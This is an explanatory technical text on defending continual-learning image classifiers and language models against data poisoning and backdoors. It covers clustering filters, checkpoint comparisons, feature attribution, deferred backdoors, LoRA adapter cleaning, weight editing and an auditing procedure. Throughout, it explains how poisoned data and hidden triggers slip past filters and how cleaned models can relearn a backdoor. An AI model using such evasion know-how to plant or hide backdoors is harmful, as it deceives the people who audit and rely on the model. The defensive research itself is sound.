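Activation clustering, a filter published in 2018, looks for poisoned examples in the training data. The team trains the model on the new batch and records the activations of the last hidden layer for every example. It then splits each label's examples into two groups by their activations. A clean label should split fairly evenly, while a poisoned one should give a large group of ordinary examples and a small group with the trigger. The team deletes the small group and retrains the model.

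Clustering activations works if the poisoned examples form their own group, as they do in the toy network. In the version where the backdoor shares neuron C, a spatula activates K at 0.1 and C at 0.8, while the knife with the sticker activates K at 0.9 and C at 2.2. These points are 1.6 apart, so clustering can separate them. Scores based on clean photographs couldn't distinguish this network from a clean one.

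A small dose of poison is harder to separate. The usual clustering method, k-means, chooses the split that most reduces the squared distances between examples and the centre of their group. If a share p of N examples has its centre at a distance d from the centre of the rest, splitting it off reduces the total by

N × p × (1 − p) × d²

If 100 of the 5,000 photographs labelled "permitted" are poisoned, splitting them off reduces the mean squared distance to the cluster centres by 0.0196 d², where d is the distance between the centres of the poisoned and clean photographs. If the label also contains equal numbers of clothes and furniture, whose centres are D apart, separating those reduces it by 0.25 D². The poison must be about 3.6 times as far from the other photographs as clothes are from furniture, or k-means will separate clothes from furniture instead of isolating the poison.

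Poisoned examples may not form a separate group. *Demon in the Variant* (2019) demonstrated a poisoning method that made triggered images hard to distinguish from legitimate ones by their features, and existing defences missed it. Min, Qin and colleagues also found triggered images mixed with clean ones at a 1% poisoning rate.

### A filter built into a continual learner

*Robust Dynamic Expansion for Continual Learning under Backdoor Attacks* (Lin, Ye and colleagues, 2026) combines a filter of this kind with a way to recover the examples it wrongly rejects. A large pre-trained image network, which stays frozen, turns each image into a list of features. For each new task, the system adds a small network called an expert and freezes it when the task ends.

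The filter first rejects any example whose label doesn't belong to the current task. It then splits each class into two groups. If the smaller group has more than 35% of the examples and the class isn't unusually large, the filter keeps both groups, since an even split probably reflects natural variety. Otherwise it keeps the more spread-out group and flags the more compact one as suspicious, because images that share a trigger should resemble each other.

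That rule works against the marketplace seller who uploads only knives. But a seller who put the sticker on knives, fireworks and medicines would produce a varied group of photographs. If that group were more spread out than the ordinary photographs, the filter would keep the poisoned photographs and reject the ordinary ones.

The new expert trains for five passes on the examples that the filter kept. The system then tries to recover the rejected ones. It gives each a new label, taken from whichever expert is most confident, and checks the gradient for that label against the gradient for the average image of the class. For the weights that lead to label y, this gradient is

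gradient = −(1 − p) h

where p is the probability the expert gives to y, and h is the list of features entering its last layer. The system keeps the example if the two gradients point in similar directions. But 1 − p affects only the gradient's length, so the test really asks whether the image's features resemble the class average. Lin and colleagues report that gradients separate right labels from wrong ones where feature distances overlap, but they measured those distances on a different set of features.

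The expert finishes training with one more pass over the kept and recovered examples. To classify a new image, the system finds the class average closest to it in the frozen network's features and uses the expert for that class. Choosing the most confident expert would be riskier, because a trigger can make an expert very confident.

Lin and colleagues poisoned 5% of the data in every task and tested three attacks: BadNets, Guo and colleagues' latent attack, and CBACL, a backdoor designed to survive continual learning. The table shows results after the last task, from one training run each.

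| Dataset | Accuracy after clean training | Accuracy after poisoned training | BadNets success | Latent attack success | CBACL success |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, 5 tasks | 99.3% | 99.0–99.2% | 0.37% | 0.31% | 0.51% |
| CIFAR-100, 10 tasks | 93.2% | 90.9–92.2% | 0.07% | 0.12% | 0.45% |
| Tiny ImageNet, 20 tasks | 93.5% | 91.2–92.1% | 0.15% | 1.20% | 0.50% |

The label check may explain much of this success. In the CIFAR-10 experiment whose settings the paper gives in most detail, the attacker's label is class 0, which belongs to the first task. Every relabelled image in the other four tasks therefore has a label from the wrong task, and the filter can reject it without clustering. At the marketplace, both labels are valid every week, so this check would catch nothing.

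It is also unclear how much good data the filter loses, because two experiments disagree on how much recovering examples helps. On CIFAR-100 with BadNets, the filter alone gave an accuracy of 55.7%. The five passes of initial training raised this to 61.8%, and recovering examples raised it to 90.7%. Choosing experts by distance then cut attack success from 1.5% to 0.07%. In a separate comparison over three runs, however, the system reached 91.4% accuracy without recovery and 91.2% with it. Choosing experts by distance, which the version without recovery presumably still did, may make up for the missing examples.

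Lin and colleagues don't report how their system performs on clean data with the defence switched off, so the defence's effect on performance with clean data is unknown. In the poisoned CIFAR-100 test, switching the defence off lowered accuracy slightly, to 89.9%, and raised attack success to 27.5%. The comparison with rival methods is also uneven, because the new system trained for six passes per task, while the listed setting for the others was one pass.

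### Comparing the model before and after

Pawlak and colleagues check the model itself. They save a checkpoint before each task, train the model on the task, and test it for signs of poisoning. If the test fails, they restore the checkpoint and skip the task.

Their test runs the task's data through both checkpoints and averages the activations in each layer. It measures how far each average moved and adds up these distances layer by layer. The running total rises more steeply after a poisoned task. The team trains several times on an early task that it assumes is clean, and uses the steepest rise from those runs as the threshold.

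This threshold caught 80% of poisoned tasks when the attacker had corrupted every class, and 60% when half the classes were corrupted. The published percentages are consistent with a test of 45 clean and 20 poisoned tasks, with one false alarm. In that test, 31% of the tasks would be poisoned, but the paper describes a mix in which 8% are.

The meaning of an alarm depends on the proportion of updates that are poisoned. Suppose 2% of the marketplace's updates are poisoned and the test detects 60% of them. An update that raises an alarm then has a 36% chance of being poisoned, so most alarms are false. If the test raises no alarm, the chance falls from 2% to about 0.8%.

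A backdoor would probably be harder to catch than these figures suggest. Pawlak and colleagues tested blurred and otherwise corrupted images, which did little damage unless the attacker altered a large part of the task. If 1% of the photographs in a batch contain the sticker and the sticker raises a neuron's activation by 2, the neuron's average activation over the batch rises by only 0.02. Ordinary changes in the photographs could easily shift the average by more than that.

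The old checkpoint is more useful for checking individual labels. At the marketplace, it already recognises knives, so its predictions differ from the seller's 100 labels. If it is wrong about 5% of the 9,900 correctly labelled photographs, its predictions differ from another 495 labels. A reviewer who looks at all 595 photographs will see the sticker in about one of every six, compared with one in 100 across the whole batch. This doesn't work for a clean-label attack, where the labels are correct.

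The images used to test accuracy shouldn't come from the new batch. In experiments by Pawlak and colleagues, the model's accuracy on poisoned tasks was reasonable when measured on images set aside from the same data, which were also poisoned, but much lower on clean test images.

Some teams receive finished updates instead of data. In *Backdoor Mitigation in Decentralized LLM Fine-Tuning* (2026), participants exchange adapters, which are small sets of extra weights, and average the ones they receive. Without a defence, the backdoor had an average success rate of 48% to 63% in the models of participants who exchanged adapters directly with the attacker. In the paper's method, CHORUS, each participant tests a received adapter with prompts before merging it, and compares its behaviour with that of their own. Participants also share their verdicts, so if most participants are honest, others can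 catch a bad adapter that one misses.

### Finding the feature behind an answer

When a team has data that contain the trigger, it can also ask which part of the input produced each answer. Høyheim, Eckhoff and colleagues (2026), in *Detecting and Eliminating Neural Network Backdoors Through Active Paths*, do this for networks with ReLU neurons. For any one input, such a network acts as a linear function along its active paths, which are those without silent neurons. Feature j then contributes

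φⱼ = βⱼ xⱼ

to the output, where xⱼ is the feature's value and βⱼ is the combined effect of all the active paths that lead from it to the output.

In the toy network, the knife's features contribute −0.9 for k and 0.2 for c, and the sticker contributes 2. These figures are the same whether the backdoor has its own neuron or shares C. The method can therefore find the sticker in both versions if someone supplies a photograph of it.

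Høyheim and colleagues tested the method on a small network that labels records of internet traffic as harmless or malicious. They poisoned 1% of the data, using unusual values in one or two features as the trigger. They then took the records that the network labeled harmless and grouped them by how much each feature contributed to the network's output. In both tests, a separate group appeared, and the trigger features differed most between that group and the main one.

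To repair the network, they deleted connections from those features into the first layer, choosing the ones on paths common among the triggered records. The table shows the share of malicious records that the network detected.

| Trigger | No trigger, before repair | With trigger, before repair | No trigger, after repair | With trigger, after repair |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One feature | 91.3% | 5.2% | 90.9% | 90.9% |
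| Two features | 90.9% | 0.0% | 90.9% | 90.5% |

In the shared toy network, this repair would cut only the connection from s to C. But photographs have no separate input for a sticker. The pixels it covers show ordinary objects in other photographs, so deleting their connections would do more harm.

The method can't distinguish a backdoor from a naturally occurring feature that the network relies on too much, so someone who knows the subject has to judge whether the feature should matter. The evidence comes from a single simulated dataset, and the researchers planted the backdoors themselves.

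### When a clean update switches the backdoor on

A backdoor that appears after an update may not have come from that update. DeferBad, an attack published in 2024, hides a backdoor in a model so that the trigger has no effect until the victim fine-tunes the model on clean data.

Suppose the dedicated toy network has an extra neuron that subtracts 1.5 whenever the sticker is in view. The knife with the sticker then scores 0.2 − 0.9 + 2 − 1.5 = −0.2, and the network rejects it. If a later update reduces that 1.5 to 1.2, the score becomes 0.1 and the knife passes. Even an exhaustive search for working triggers before that update would have found nothing.

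This can happen even when the attacker hasn't deliberately hidden the backdoor. In Hu, Hu and colleagues' largest model, for example, clean fine-tuning strengthened the backdoor. A team therefore has to repeat its tests on the updated checkpoint, even if the old one passed and the new data are clean.

Restoring the previous checkpoint doesn't fix a deferred backdoor, because the checkpoint still contains it and the next clean update may activate it again. To find the source, the team can apply the same update to a different model that it trusts. If the backdoor appears there too, the data are probably poisoned; otherwise, the original model's starting checkpoint is the more likely source. Before relying on a newly downloaded model, the team can also fine-tune a copy on clean data and scan the result.

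### Going back and retraining

Returning to an old checkpoint is the most complete repair if the checkpoint is older than the poison. If the seller poisoned the week 10 update and the team finds out in week 24, the team has to return to the week 9 checkpoint and loses 15 weeks of learning. It also has to restore or clean the replay store.

The team can recover most of that learning by repeating the later updates without the suspect data. If it knows who uploaded each photograph, it can leave out everything from the seller. A filter that catches 95 of the 100 poisoned photographs would leave five in the batch. Five may be too few to plant a backdoor, but Zhong and colleagues got a strong effect by poisoning 0.1% of one task, which would be ten photographs here.

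Language models are expensive to retrain, so many teams update them with adapters. The most common type, low-rank adaptation or LoRA, leaves the original weights W unchanged and adds the product of two thin matrices:

W_new = W + βBA

where β is a fixed scale. If B has eight columns, the adapter can change a layer's output in at most eight directions. Should a poisoned update exist only as an adapter, deleting it restores the earlier model exactly. This no longer works once the team has merged the adapter into the weights and thrown away the original.

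Training an adapter on clean data is a poor way to remove a backdoor from the underlying model. Luong and Chen (2026), in *Why LoRA Fails to Forget*, attribute this partly to how weakly LoRA changes the weights. Such training is unlikely to work as well as the slanted learning-rate schedule that removed backdoors from small image classifiers.

### Editing the weights

In November 2026, the Russian security site SecurityLab published *Ваш ИИ может быть заминирован* ("Your AI may be booby-trapped"; Antipov, 2026). The article reports that scientists have found a way to disable backdoors before they activate, but it describes three methods from three papers.

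One of them removes a backdoor from an adapter without retraining it. According to the article, the method cut attack success from nearly 100% to below 10%. Fu and Gao (2026), in *Suppression Is Not Erasure*, attribute it to Li and Kim and give the formula:

ΔW_clean = (I − UUᵀ) ΔW (I − VVᵀ)

Here ΔW is the adapter's change to a layer's weights, and I is the identity matrix. The columns of V are the input directions the backdoor responds to, and the columns of U are the output directions it acts through. The formula removes both sets of directions from the adapter.

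Fu and Gao then tested whether the backdoor was gone. They trained cleaned adapters, whose attack success rate had fallen to zero, on five poisoned examples. After one pass, the attack success rate was back to 92% to 100% for most of the methods they tested, including the one above. A clean model with a new adapter was still at 0% after one pass, so the cleaned adapters must have kept some trace of the backdoor. Sha and colleagues found similar traces in repaired image classifiers.

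After a second pass, the clean model also reached 100%, so the result matters most when an attacker can poison only a small amount of data. Some of the tests used only 12 prompts, and an ordinary update would mix the five examples with thousands of clean ones.

Fu and Gao propose a method that replaces six directions with directions from a harmless reference, without further training. Over 50 prompts and three runs, it kept the attack's success rate at about 1% after one pass and 43% after two. The method can find the directions without the trigger, by adding polite phrases such as "thank you" to ordinary prompts. This works because the backdoor dominates the adapters they studied, so almost any added phrase produces a change in roughly the backdoor's direction. In an adapter that had learned a lot of useful material, the method might remove a useful skill instead.

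The second method in the SecurityLab article has to be in place before the poisoned data arrives. The team adds several extra blocks to the model and trains it so that the malicious behaviour collects in one of them, then switches that block off. Antipov reports that the attack success rate fell from 100% to between 0% and 10% in most tests.

The third, from *Purifying Generative LLMs from Backdoors without Prior Knowledge or Clean Reference* (Li and Kim, 2026), is for a team that doesn't know the trigger and has no clean version of the model. The team makes several copies of the suspect model and plants a different known backdoor in each. It looks for components that change in all the copies, suppresses them in the suspect model and fine-tunes it briefly to restore its normal abilities. In a simpler procedure from *Dummy Backdoor as a Defense* (2026), the team plants one known backdoor in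 the model and then trains it away, hoping that this also removes the unknown one. Both methods depend on the unknown backdoor working through the same components as the planted ones.

Editing can also damage the model's safety training. *Removing the NEEDLE in the Haystack* (2026) found that a backdoor in a language model can be represented as a single direction, but this direction overlaps with the directions that make the model refuse harmful requests. Deleting the backdoor direction outright made the models less safe. The paper's method, which requires information about the trigger, caused little loss of safety or ability across six attacks.

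A team that edits weights when it only suspects a backdoor will sometimes edit a clean model, so it needs to know how the repair affects clean models. *Plato's Form* (2026) tested its repair on models without a backdoor and found that they still performed well on ordinary tasks. The same test is useful for pruning, which can remove old skills that the team's test data don't cover.

### An order of work for the auditor

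Before the first update, the auditor should collect a set of trusted inputs that covers every past task and store it apart from the training stream. For each update, the team should keep:

- the checkpoint from before the update, and any adapter as a separate file
- the exact training data, with the source of each example
- the contents of the replay store
- the training code and settings, including the random seed

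Together these let the team undo an update or repeat it without a suspect source. Keeping adapters separate also saves space, since the adapters Fu and Gao describe change less than 1% of a model's parameters.

When a new batch arrives, the auditor should compare its labels with the old checkpoint's answers, run a clustering filter on it, and have someone review any examples that either check flags. After training, the auditor should compare the old and new checkpoints on the trusted inputs and on the batch itself. As the last step before release, the auditor should test known triggers on the new checkpoint and search it for unknown ones.

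| Check | What a pass allows the auditor to say | What it can miss |
|---|---|---|
| Labels against the old checkpoint | The old model agrees with the labels, apart from cases a reviewer has cleared | Clean-label poison, or a class the old model doesn't know |
| Clustering filter | The filter found no separate suspicious group | Small doses, varied poison and triggered examples that look ordinary |
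| Old and new checkpoints on trusted inputs | The model changed no more than it usually does on these inputs | A backdoor that does nothing without the trigger |
| Old and new checkpoints on the new batch | Average activations moved no more than usual | A small share of triggered examples |
| Feature contributions on the new batch | No group of examples depends on a suspicious feature | A trigger that is absent from the batch or spread over many features |
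| Known triggers | These triggers rarely work on this checkpoint | Every other trigger, and a deferred backdoor |
| Trigger search | The search found no working trigger of the types it covers | Other types, and weakened or deferred backdoors |

Testing a known trigger lets the auditor set an upper limit on how often it works. If the auditor adds the sticker to 300 independently chosen photographs of banned goods and none passes, the sticker's success rate is below 1% with 95% confidence. With only 30 photographs, the limit is about 10%.

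A full trigger search may take too long to run on every release. If the auditor can search only one release in four, choosing at random is better than following a schedule that an attacker could learn. If each release independently has a 25% chance of being searched, a backdoor that lasts for four releases has a 68% chance of being present during at least one search.

If a check finds something suspicious, the team should stop further updates and return to an earlier checkpoint while it investigates. It should keep the suspect checkpoint and data, because they may contain the only copies of the trigger. Repeating the update on a trusted model can help show whether the poison was in the data or in the starting checkpoint.

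The safest repair is then to retrain from a checkpoint older than the poison. If no such checkpoint exists, the team can edit the weights instead. Either way, the auditor should rerun all the checks on the repaired model and confirm that it still has its old skills and safety behaviour. If the trigger is known, the auditor can also train copies of the repaired model and a clean model on a few poisoned examples. If the repaired model's copy learns the backdoor much faster, the repair did not fully remove the backdoor.
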